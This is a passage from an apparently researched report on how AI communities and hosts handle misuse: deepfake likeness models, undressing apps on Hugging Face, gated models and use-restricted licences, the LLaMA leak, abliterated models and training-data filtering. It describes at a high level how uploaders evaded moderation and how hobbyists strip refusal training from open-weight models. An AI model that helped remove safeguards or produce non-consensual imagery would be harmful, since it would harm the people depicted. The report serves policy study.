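Much like volunteers on an open-source project, the archivists divided up the search, shared a program for copying models in bulk and built a public index. They also hid what they were doing from Hugging Face by giving the copies bland names that did not mention the person depicted. They would have had little reason to do this if they thought their uploads complied with the site's rules. By contrast, the developer who forked roop openly advertised the fork as "uncensored".

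Not everyone who used these sites agreed with the archivists. In a Hugging Face forum post titled *Urgent Community Concern*, one user warned that people could use image tools to make explicit pictures from photographs of innocent people, and asked the moderators to act. A few determined people can preserve a model for everyone, but users who object can only report it and wait. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the archive.

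### Hugging Face's rules and its response

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people it shows. It is less clear whether the policy also forbids likeness models in general. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against publishing content without the consent of "the people represented", and conclude that every likeness model on the site probably broke it. 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found no explicit ban on such models. A likeness model doesn't show anyone until somebody uses it to make an image, so a host that wants to forbid these models should name them in its policy, as Civitai eventually did.

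Some of the copies broke the policy on either reading. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found dozens whose file names showed they were for making pornography of particular celebrities. One, online for almost five months, was for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face's leaders almost certainly knew about the issue, since a group of its executives had called such pornography a "massively harmful practice" in *Teen Vogue* the year before.

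Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. It told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. Transformer sent a list of links. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models, and it had not banned the most prolific uploaders.

Little had changed a year later. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content from most of the accounts in the earlier investigation, but the accounts were still there. Another user was hosting more than a dozen models for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. In 2022, Hugging Face had blocked GPT-4chan, a single notorious model, within days. It has been much slower to act on thousands of obscure models,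 which it would have to look for.

### The audit of Hugging Face Spaces

By 2026, making a fake nude often did not require a likeness model. Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million Spaces, small web apps that let people run a model in a browser without installing anything. In an image-editing Space, a visitor uploads a photograph and describes the change they want. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, separately examines these apps' safeguards, capabilities and use.

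To check for safeguards, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. A language model then read the code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output for explicit content, and none checked the visitor's request or photograph. Most of those that checked the output used a ready-made filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, so adding one can't be very difficult.

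An app without a filter could still be safe if its model refused harmful requests. Bouchaud therefore tested the models behind nine of the top-ranked image editors with an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and one plain request to undress them. Seven of the models complied. The test was small, but ordinary visitors would probably have got the same result because it involved no tricks. Stan notes that mainstream tools such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests.

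To find out what people asked for, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces as decoys. They did not advertise them for sexual use, and they told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to. The decoys recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked some of them by hand.

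About 790 of these requests (73%) were sexual. About 655 of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, who was a woman in 95% of cases. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of all requests.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum, because a Space that openly offered sexual content would attract more requests for it. The figure could be too high for ordinary image editors, though, because the decoys never worked. Someone who wanted to remove a background may have gone elsewhere after one error, while someone refused by every mainstream tool may have tried several wordings, each counted as a new submission. The researchers also could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people. Even if the true share were much lower, a few unknown apps on a very large site would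 still have received hundreds of requests for sexual content a week.

### Whether Hugging Face could do more

AI Forensics informed Hugging Face before publishing. The company did not answer WIRED's questions about its moderation in time for the magazine's first report on 28 July, though some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED contacted it. It apparently replied soon afterwards, since Senator Margaret Hassan cites WIRED for the company's position in a letter of 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors had adopted and said it was working on this, but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

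Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could easily do both. Hugging Face has a point, since developers write the code for their own Spaces and a single filter may not fit every app. But it can find the worst apps without watching every request. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can generate NCII, and said it had used the tool to find such apps among the Spaces.

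If seven of nine leading image editors fail the test, a company that deleted every failing app would also delete tools that people use to restore old family photographs. Requiring those apps to filter their output would be more proportionate. False alarms could also affect many developers on a site this size. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 apps, 1,000 developers would have reason to appeal.

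Governments had more influence over Hugging Face than its users did, just as payment firms had more influence over Civitai than its users did. Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many Spaces it had removed and whether it had ever tried platform-wide filtering. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police's reporting service for illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

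On 16 June, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems for making NCII, to apply from 2 December 2026. Stan worries that a law against undressing apps will miss the tools on hosts like Hugging Face, because those tools may not be apps. But Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as also covering systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images. That could include many general-purpose editors, but regulators would have to decide whether the host, the Space's author or the model's developer is responsible.

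### Where the models circulate now

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied the 4chan board where people request fake sexual images. The same board featured in the research on the closure of MrDeepFakes. They collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026, about eight months after Civitai's ban, and used automated classifiers to identify 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos.

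They also followed the links users had posted and found 4,216 models they could still download. Publishers described 1,451 of these as sexual, and 864 of those were likeness models. Judging by their titles, the likeness models depicted 492 celebrities, nearly all of them women.

Almost all of the sexual models (98.7%) came through a single site that archives models removed from other hosts. Cui and colleagues withhold its name to avoid sending people there. Nearly all the models they found there had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face, and 63% had been deleted from the original host at least once. They conclude that deletion rarely removes a model from the internet, and that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

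The second half of that conclusion is sensible, but the 63% supports the first half less strongly than it seems to. Cui and colleagues counted only working links, so a model that a host had deleted and nobody had saved could not appear in their data. The archivist's account of many thousands of lost models and the gap between 50,000 deletions and 5,000 known copies both suggest that such models exist. They were probably less popular, though, since people tend to save models that others want.

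Relying on one archive also makes models harder for beginners to find. In 2024, anyone who searched Civitai for a celebrity's name could find a model with sample pictures and ratings. After the ban, experienced users who knew where to look lost very little, but beginners first had to learn that the archive existed, usually from people already involved. Makers of new likeness models lost their largest audience, along with tips and bounties.

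On the 4chan board, Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five sexual fakes and together had posted about a fifth of the total. Some built a reputation by answering requests often, and some used their free work to attract paying customers. Seventeen also gave others practical guidance on making such pictures. In the face-swapping project that Widder studied, members could be banned for asking for such guidance.

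The board's users also wanted pictures of people for whom no likeness model existed. Three quarters of the 16,876 requests and 56% of the images and videos concerned people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had found only 4.7%, but they looked at public collections of models and at a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, so some of the difference comes from where the researchers looked. Better tools are probably also part of the explanation. Current image editors and video generators can work from a single photograph of a classmate or colleague, and removing every likeness model from the internet would not prevent that.

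## Gated models and licences that restrict use

Civitai and Hugging Face mostly removed models after people had downloaded them. A model's author can set conditions before anyone downloads it by gating the files, attaching a licence that forbids certain uses, or both. Hobbyists who build on the model then inherit those conditions, at least formally.

### How a gate works

Hugging Face built its first gate in a hurry during the dispute over GPT-4chan. Its user guide, *Gated models*, describes the current version. A new model has no gate until its author turns on access requests in the settings. Visitors must then log in and agree to share their username and email address with the author before they can access the files. The author can also add checkboxes and questions about a visitor's employer, country or purpose. In the guide's sample form, visitors select research, education or "other"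 as their purpose and promise not to run experiments that harm people.

Approval is automatic unless the author changes the setting, so a visitor who submits the form gets the files at once, without anyone reviewing the answers. Under manual approval, the author receives the request by email and accepts or rejects it. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, so each member of a research team has to ask separately. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, organisations with a paid subscription can put a single gate on a whole collection, and one approval covers every model in it, including models added later.

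The author can withdraw access at any time without notice, even from someone the system approved automatically. A person who loses access can no longer download the files or any updates from the page, but the copy already on their computer still works. The author also keeps a list of everyone who requested access, with names, email addresses and times, and can use it to warn people about a fault, but cannot see what they do with the model.

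Manual approval can also turn away people with harmless plans. An independent researcher, landrock0720, wanted to use SAM 3, a Meta model that outlines objects in pictures, to label images of industrial materials. Meta refused access, and the researcher appealed in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user could not understand why Meta had refused them access on Hugging Face to a model they had already obtained from Meta's own site. Someone replied that Meta's employees made these decisions by hand, and that other copies were available to anyone who looked.

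### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights free to researchers in universities, government, civil society and company laboratories. Applicants had to accept a licence that banned commercial use, and Meta considered each application individually.

A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. The link used a file-sharing system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Another person proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the link to its instructions to save bandwidth. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released free software that could run the smaller models on a laptop.

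Meta's files could have leaked even if its reviewers were careful, because one person can undo a gate for everybody, just as one person could undo the norm against copying GPT-2. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 63%.

Meta kept approving researchers. It also sent copyright notices to hosts, and one notice led GitHub to remove a download tool. The notices made copies harder to find on well-known sites but had little effect on the file-sharing network. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before the release.

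Researchers who worked under their own names were more careful than the leaker. To comply with Meta's licence, the university team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get the original weights separately. Other groups avoided Meta's restrictions by training replacements that anyone could download and use commercially, such as MosaicML's MPT.

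In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 on much looser terms. Almost any business could use it, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Users had to fill in a form on Meta's site and accept a list of forbidden uses. Meta now mainly recorded who asked for the weights and largely stopped choosing who could have them. The leak was probably only one reason for the change, since Meta also had a commercial interest in getting developers to build on its models.

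### How a use-restricted licence is meant to travel

BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that Hugging Face helped to organise, published a licence in May 2022 that restricts how people may use its language model BLOOM. A similar licence accompanied Stable Diffusion that August. Both are Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let anyone copy, modify and sell the model but prohibit a list of specific uses.

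Stable Diffusion's licence prohibited uses including breaking the law, harming children, harassing people and giving medical advice, but it did not mention sexual images made without consent. Someone who made such an image privately, in a place where no law forbade it, could have argued that the licence allowed it.

Under Stable Diffusion's RAIL licence, anyone who trains the model further and publishes the result can choose most of the terms for their version, but they have to include the list of forbidden uses and tell their users about it. Anyone who adapts that version has the same duty to their own users. The GNU General Public License also applies to modified versions in much the same way, but it passes on freedoms instead of prohibitions.

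If one of Ben's users harasses a woman with pictures from the model, Stable Diffusion's developers could sue under the licence because they hold rights in the model, and perhaps Ana and Ben could too, because of what they added. The woman normally could not, because she is not a party to the licence, although other laws may help her. Enforcement therefore depends on developers who were not harmed themselves and would have to pay for a lawsuit against someone they may be unable to identify.

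A developer who sues to enforce a licence's use restrictions might lose. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that copyright largely does not cover model weights, so there may be nothing to license. The developer could still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the files from a friend may not have. Henderson and Lemley found that some companies had suspended users' accounts for violations, but no developer had sought damages or an injunction in court to enforce such terms. A gate could help in a lawsuit because it records that a particular account accepted the terms.

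### The dispute over the word "open"

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, does not count use-restricted licences as open source. Under its definition, a licence must not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. Its 2024 definition of open source AI also requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, which rules out manual approval as well.

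The rule also has a practical justification, because a prohibition aimed at one abuse can also prevent a useful application. The ban on medical advice, for instance, could deter a clinic from producing pictures for its patients. Stallman's prediction that such lists would multiply has partly come true. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examined seven licences and found 77 clauses, which amounted to 22 distinct restrictions.

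Supporters of RAIL licences accept that the licences are not open source, but argue that they give developers who are worried about misuse an option between publishing a model for every purpose and keeping it private. They also propose standardising the growing number of lists of restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) describes a licence generator that offers developers 25 ready-made clauses.

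Supporters of use restrictions have a good case that authors should be able to say which uses they object to, but a weaker case that a licence will prevent those uses. If nobody sues, the restrictions mainly burden people who read licences and obey them.

### How many models carry these terms

Three counts suggest that use restrictions apply to a sizeable minority of models on Hugging Face. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* covers the whole site in 2025. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) also covers the whole site, with data up to April 2025. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers only the top 500 models.

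| Source | Models with a known licence status | Share under restrictive AI licences |
|---|---|---|
| *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* | Almost 650,000 | 12.1% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 605,367 | 19.0% |
| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* | 500 | 21.2% |

The shares differ partly because the researchers grouped licences differently. The lowest figure is for RAIL licences, while Jewitt and colleagues counted all licences written for machine learning. The figure for the top 500 combines custom licences that include a use policy (17.8%) with Google's Gemma models (3.4%), which have a separate use policy. In all three counts, ordinary open-source or permissive licences covered more than 60% of models. More than a million of the 1.7 million model repositories in the 2025 count had no licence.

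Stable Diffusion seems to have done much to spread these terms. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, image generators were the most common type of model with a use-restricted licence, because so many people adapted Stable Diffusion. Many hobbyists thus adopted a list of forbidden uses by building on a model that already had one, so their use of the licence is weak evidence that they agreed with the list.

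### Where the terms disappear

People who modify a model often publish it under a different licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced such changes through the family trees of some 2 million models on Hugging Face. It listed the licences so that most changes ran from one higher in the list to one lower down. Seven of the first eight were commercial or otherwise restrictive, with Gemma's first, so terms tended to become looser when licences changed, the reverse of what RAIL licences were meant to achieve.

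Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for Python applications that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models by name, and checked that the code ran the model. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the application's files. In 35.5% of 362,424 pairs, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. Most of these conflicts (84.9%) paired a machine-learning licence with a permissive one. When a model had a machine-learning licence, the application had a licence of the same kind in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences such as the GPL, which programmers have had decades to get used to.

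The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues defined a conflict. They treated machine-learning licences as requiring an application to include the original terms. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, the same links produced conflict rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. They consider the older rules out of date because those rules don't account for what is special about AI licences.

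Another reason to doubt that a third of these links break the law is that the application's developer may never have distributed the model. A program that mentions a model by name usually downloads it from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. The licence is still on the model's page, and if the model is gated, each user has to accept the terms there. But someone who reads only the application's licence will probably conclude that anything is allowed. The 0.4% is therefore good evidence that users of applications don't learn about the restrictions, and weaker evidence that developers have broken them.

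Jewitt and colleagues estimate that developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts at this stage by choosing a different licence. This suggests that most of these developers were careless or confused and did not particularly object to the restrictions.

### Versions with the safeguards removed

Companies usually train their language models to refuse dangerous requests before they publish the weights. Some hobbyists remove this training and share the result. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. A language model sorted the search results and nobody checked the sorting, so the totals are approximate. The models and copies together make up well under 1% of the more than 2 million models on the site.

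However, the number was rising quickly. People published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once the work required much less skill. The safeguards seem to be gone. In a pilot test of whether models would help terrorists, CTC Sentinel (2026) reported almost no guardrails on these versions.

Makers of modified models commonly argue that a computer should do what its owner asks, and that companies train their own cultural assumptions into models. Novelists and security testers also run into refusals that serve no purpose for them. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study whose researchers released their own modified models, argues that comparable versions of most of the models it covers were already public. That is a reasonable defence of a single release, but each release also makes later ones easier to excuse.

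The same researchers held back their versions of one Gemma model because Google's terms forbid attempts to get round its safety filters. The licence influenced people who publish under their own names, as LLaMA's had influenced the Vicuna team, but it had little practical effect because others had already posted modified copies of that Gemma model.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub built with these models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware. The rest could be used for good or harm. Removing an original model from Hugging Face does little to prevent such uses, because each has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies in other accounts. But three accounts made 52% of those copies, so a host would have more effect by starting with them.

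### Leaving the material out

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its refusals, but restoring knowledge the model never acquired is harder. A developer can therefore try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the company's most capable open-weight model of its size.

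Moonshot had reason to doubt that refusals would be enough. According to NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. K3's licence did not obviously help either. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes only commercial conditions, such as a branding requirement for large businesses.

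Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at breaking into software as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model learned by trial and error. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and allowed it three attempts to write a working attack on each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of two other models.

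| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on these tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. A model that solves four in five of the tasks is still very useful to an attacker. Writing an attack takes much the same skills as writing and repairing any other program, so Moonshot could not have removed the ability completely without making the model worse at its main job.

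Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes it, which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's own figures, it succeeded. The released model scored below DeepSeek's, which people could already download, and Moonshot says it is also behind the best closed models. This resembles the argument that comparable versions are already public, except that Moonshot gave up some performance to make it true.

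Leaving material out of a model's training data probably works better for specialised knowledge than for a general skill. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, working with EleutherAI, filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a language model's training data. The model performed as well as before on unrelated tests and resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

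### What a gate achieves

A gate puts some people off. Someone who is merely curious may not want to give a name and email address, and manual approval can take days. The delay matters most when no other copy exists. Once a model is popular, many people get it from somebody other than its developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress and repackage models. One community account had 16.4% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer. A person who downloads an ungated copy from an intermediary may never see the developer's access form.

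The record of who requested access is more useful for contacting honest users than for catching dishonest ones, because Hugging Face does not verify the contact details. Meta had a record of everyone it approved for LLaMA, but it has never publicly identified the leaker. A record may still deter people who have to use their real names. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* gated the five models for which it had found no public equivalent, but approved every request automatically, to record which accounts downloaded them without refusing anyone.

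A gate is a better way to state a norm than a licence alone, because visitors have to agree to it before they get the files. That may influence someone who has not thought about the harm, or who would be embarrassed to break an explicit promise. But it depends entirely on the author wanting to set limits, and the people who re-uploaded Civitai's likeness models were trying to keep them available.

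Gates probably work best for specialised models that few people want, because the author can read each application properly and the applicants often have a professional reputation to lose. Lauren Oakden-Rayner's proposal to treat risky models like medical data suits these models, but is much less suited to a popular image generator, because thousands of strangers will apply for access.

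## When communities adopt norms and when they enforce them

All seven cases produced a rule, or at least a public request, against some kind of misuse. They differ much more in what could happen to someone who ignored it.

| Case | Who made the rule | What prompted it | Strongest sanction | What happened to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Researchers, then companies such as Google | Vendors who left flaws unfixed | Publishing the flaw | Vendors fixed most flaws on time; effect on attacks unknown |
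| Amateur biology | Delegates from local groups, then laboratories | Official suspicion, and a think tank's help | None in the codes; a ban from the laboratory | No known serious accidents, perhaps because few amateurs could cause one |
| Language models | OpenAI, then researchers who agreed with it | Fear of fake text, then anger at GPT-4chan | Criticism; Hugging Face's block on downloads | A few months' delay for GPT-2; copies of GPT-4chan survived |
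| Face-swapping | Maintainers | Their own views, and penalties from hosts | Refusal of help and a ban from the forum | Unknown |
| Undressing apps | GitHub | Press reports and proposed laws | Removal of the project | Unknown on GitHub; growing on other sites |
| Likeness models | Civitai | A payment firm | Deletion of the model | About one in ten deleted models soon reappeared elsewhere |
| Gates and licences | Models' authors | Worry about misuse, and commercial interests | Loss of access or, in theory, a lawsuit | Unknown |

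The sanctions that members can impose themselves are mostly mild. Only a company can delete a project or block a download, and even Project Zero is a team inside a company. None of the seven cases includes a count of the harm before and after the rule, so they are better evidence of when communities act than of how much good their actions do.

### Lessons from fisheries and chemical plants

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share something they could easily overuse, such as a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal. Many economists had assumed that such people would ruin it unless a government or a private owner took charge. Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had collapsed, and in 1990 she published eight features of the lasting ones. Her chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009) restates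 them, roughly as follows:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. What people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. The users, or monitors who answer to them, watch for violations.
5. Punishments start small and increase.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
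8. If the resource is large, small groups operate within larger ones.

Ostrom reports that 24 of 33 later studies moderately or highly supported these principles and only one strongly contradicted them. She also describes a small punishment she saw in Nepal. When a farmer ignored a warning about breaking the irrigation rules, neighbours could take one of the farmer's cows and keep it in the middle of the village until the farmer paid a modest fee. Everyone knew whose cow it was, so embarrassment was the main punishment.

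A shared AI tool differs from a fishery in who gets hurt. Fishers who take too much leave less for one another, so they have a reason to watch each other. Someone who makes NCII harms a woman who has probably never heard of the program, and the program's other users lose nothing. Ostrom notes that people in one-off experiments contribute on average 40 to 60% of the ideal amount to a common good, although simple theory predicts they will contribute nothing. That much restraint would help a fishery, since many fish survive if half the fishers hold back, but it would not keep a program private, because a single person can publish it for everyone.

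Chemical companies are a closer comparison, since their pollution mostly hurts other people. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

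King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the codes reduced pollution. They used the emissions reports that US law requires, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity. For each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

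Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox accounted for fixed differences between firms, though this test relied on only the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The safest reading is that membership did not speed up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could cite real progress to which the codes may have contributed nothing.

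Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate about whether voluntary pollution programmes work, and research on Responsible Care points both ways. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) accounts for firms choosing whether to join, and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) finds that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100. The codes may have done better on accidents because an accident can wreck the firm's own plant and make the news, while routine emissions seldom do either.

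King and Lenox argue that the firms were really protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can defend by changing what people think of its members without changing what the members do. The face-swapping maintainers were in a similar position, since they worried about their project's reputation.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. If leaving is easy, those who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Free-software licences make one kind of exit very easy by letting anyone fork a project. Voice tends to be weak online. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, point out that members of online communities have plenty of chances to express themselves but generally no direct control over policy.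 In GitHub's thread on deepfake tools, for example, developers wrote at length and GitHub did not change the policy text.

These theories suggest five conditions that should make self-governance more likely.

### Members agree that the use is harmful

Security researchers argued for decades about when to publish a flaw, but hardly any of them wanted criminals to break into users' computers. That shared aim let them agree on disclosure deadlines without a law. But a host can evidently adopt a rule it does not believe in, since Civitai was still praising likeness models in the announcement that banned them.

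Agreement also depends on who counts as a member. People in a fishing village know who belongs to it, as Ostrom's principle about boundaries requires, but "the AI community" has no list of members. Hundreds of researchers condemned what Kilcher did with GPT-4chan, while his viewers mostly enjoyed it. Both groups could claim to speak for people who build AI models, and Kilcher could choose which group's opinion to care about.

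People may need to talk before they agree. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom cites, participants overused a shared resource when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. Leahy talked to his critics and the Brown students did not. Both decisions fit this result, but two decisions are weak evidence.

### Other people can see a violation

Anyone can check the date to see whether a vendor has missed Project Zero's deadline. Monitoring is about as easy in a Peruvian irrigation system described by Trawick, whom Ostrom quotes. Farmers with adjoining fields water them on the same day in a known order, so each one watches while a neighbour finishes. When someone swaps faces on a home computer, nobody is in a similar position to watch.

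But seeing a violation does not always lead to punishment. The face-swapping maintainer who found signs of pornography in crash logs took no action.

Communities that can't see the harmful act often forbid something broader that they can see. The face-swapping project banned all sexual content from its channels, and Civitai removed even innocent likenesses. Such rules are much easier to enforce, but they stop people who were doing nothing wrong.

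### Someone controls a thing that violators need

Control over a resource does little to enforce a norm unless whoever has it is willing to refuse access. Community laboratories can insist on approving experiments because they own the benches. Google could similarly have withheld the free computing time that people needed to copy GPT-2, but it provided it.

The strength of a sanction also depends on how often violators need what is being withheld. An amateur biologist needs a lab bench for every experiment, and a developer who publishes on GitHub needs it for every update, so a ban keeps affecting them. People have to obtain a model file only once. Meta could decide who received LLaMA until someone leaked it, and after that Meta had very little left to withhold. A beginner may need help many times, so refusing to answer their questions may be an effective sanction even though it looks weak.

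### An outsider threatens something worse

Nash examined the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government thought untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. Civitai fits this pattern, since it removed likeness models within days of losing its card payments. The founder of roop was an exception, adding a content check with no sign that a host had asked for one. Some developers act on their own views, although the founder had surely heard what people used such programs for.

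A vague threat and a specific demand seem to have different effects. Amateur biologists responded to general official suspicion with codes that had no penalties. Civitai faced specific demands from a company that could check the site for compliance.

King and Lenox similarly compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the safety body that American nuclear operators set up for themselves. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. The researchers suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can check what members do and punish them. King repeats the point in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adding that the better programmes give members a forum for making new rules. Responsible Care made independent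 certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

Outside pressure tends to work less well if members get no say in the resulting rules. Ostrom recounts Gautam and Shivakoti's comparison of two forests in Nepal. A government office ran one of them, the villagers had no way to influence its rules, and the forest was deteriorating. The other had been badly degraded under the state, but it grew back after the government handed it to a group of users who wrote their own rules. Civitai's users had no say either, and some of them organised to undo the ban. A vote might not have helped, because many of them would have voted to keep the models. The villagers wanted their forest to survive, but a majority of a tool's users may not mind a harm that falls on other people.

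### Leaving is costly

ReActor's developer added a nudity detector to get back onto GitHub because its users were there. But restrictions can apparently last even when developers could easily abandon them. Anyone could fork roop, and one developer advertised an "uncensored" fork, yet the two most popular successors both kept filters.

This is probably because copying code is much easier than moving a community. In *Forked communities* (2025), a talk at the open-source developer conference FOSDEM, the speaker could think of only seven or eight big forks that had split a community in the history of open source until about ten years ago. The speaker's first rule is that a fork succeeds only when a project's owner puts the entire community at risk. A nudity filter annoys some users but doesn't affect most of the others, so it is unlikely to cause such a split. The maintainers in Widder's study,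 who expected everyone to leave over a filter, were probably too pessimistic.

The difficulty of leaving a community restrains developers and regular members much more than occasional users. Someone who wants only a model file to make one abusive video has no need of a community. The archivists who copied Civitai's models to Hugging Face brought a small community with them.

### Why enforcing a rule is harder than adopting one

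Ostrom treats overuse, making rules and getting people to follow them as separate problems. A good rule benefits everyone, including members who didn't help write it, so each member is tempted to leave the writing to others. Each is also tempted to leave enforcement to others.

In the seven cases, either agreement among the people in charge or a threat from outside was usually enough to produce a rule. A statement in a README takes an afternoon to write and may improve the project's reputation the same day. Enforcement takes time every week and can lose a project users, income or useful information. Enforcement was most dependable where someone could see violations, controlled something violators kept needing, and had a reason to accept the work and the losses. For example, Google pays Project Zero's staff to follow up on deadlines, and the director of a community laboratory has to work in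 the same room as a careless member.

The enforcer's own interests explain the awkward cases better than any of the five conditions. Google wanted people to use its chips and the face-swapping maintainer wanted more crash logs, so neither had much reason to act. Reporters had given Hugging Face links to offending models, but it still left the most prolific uploaders' accounts in place. More moderation would have cost it money, and no payment firm was threatening to leave.

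Unlike the other conditions, how hard it is for members to leave mainly affects what enforcement achieves. A forum can ban every member who asks about pornography and still prevent very little if a rival forum accepts them.

### The cases that nobody hears about

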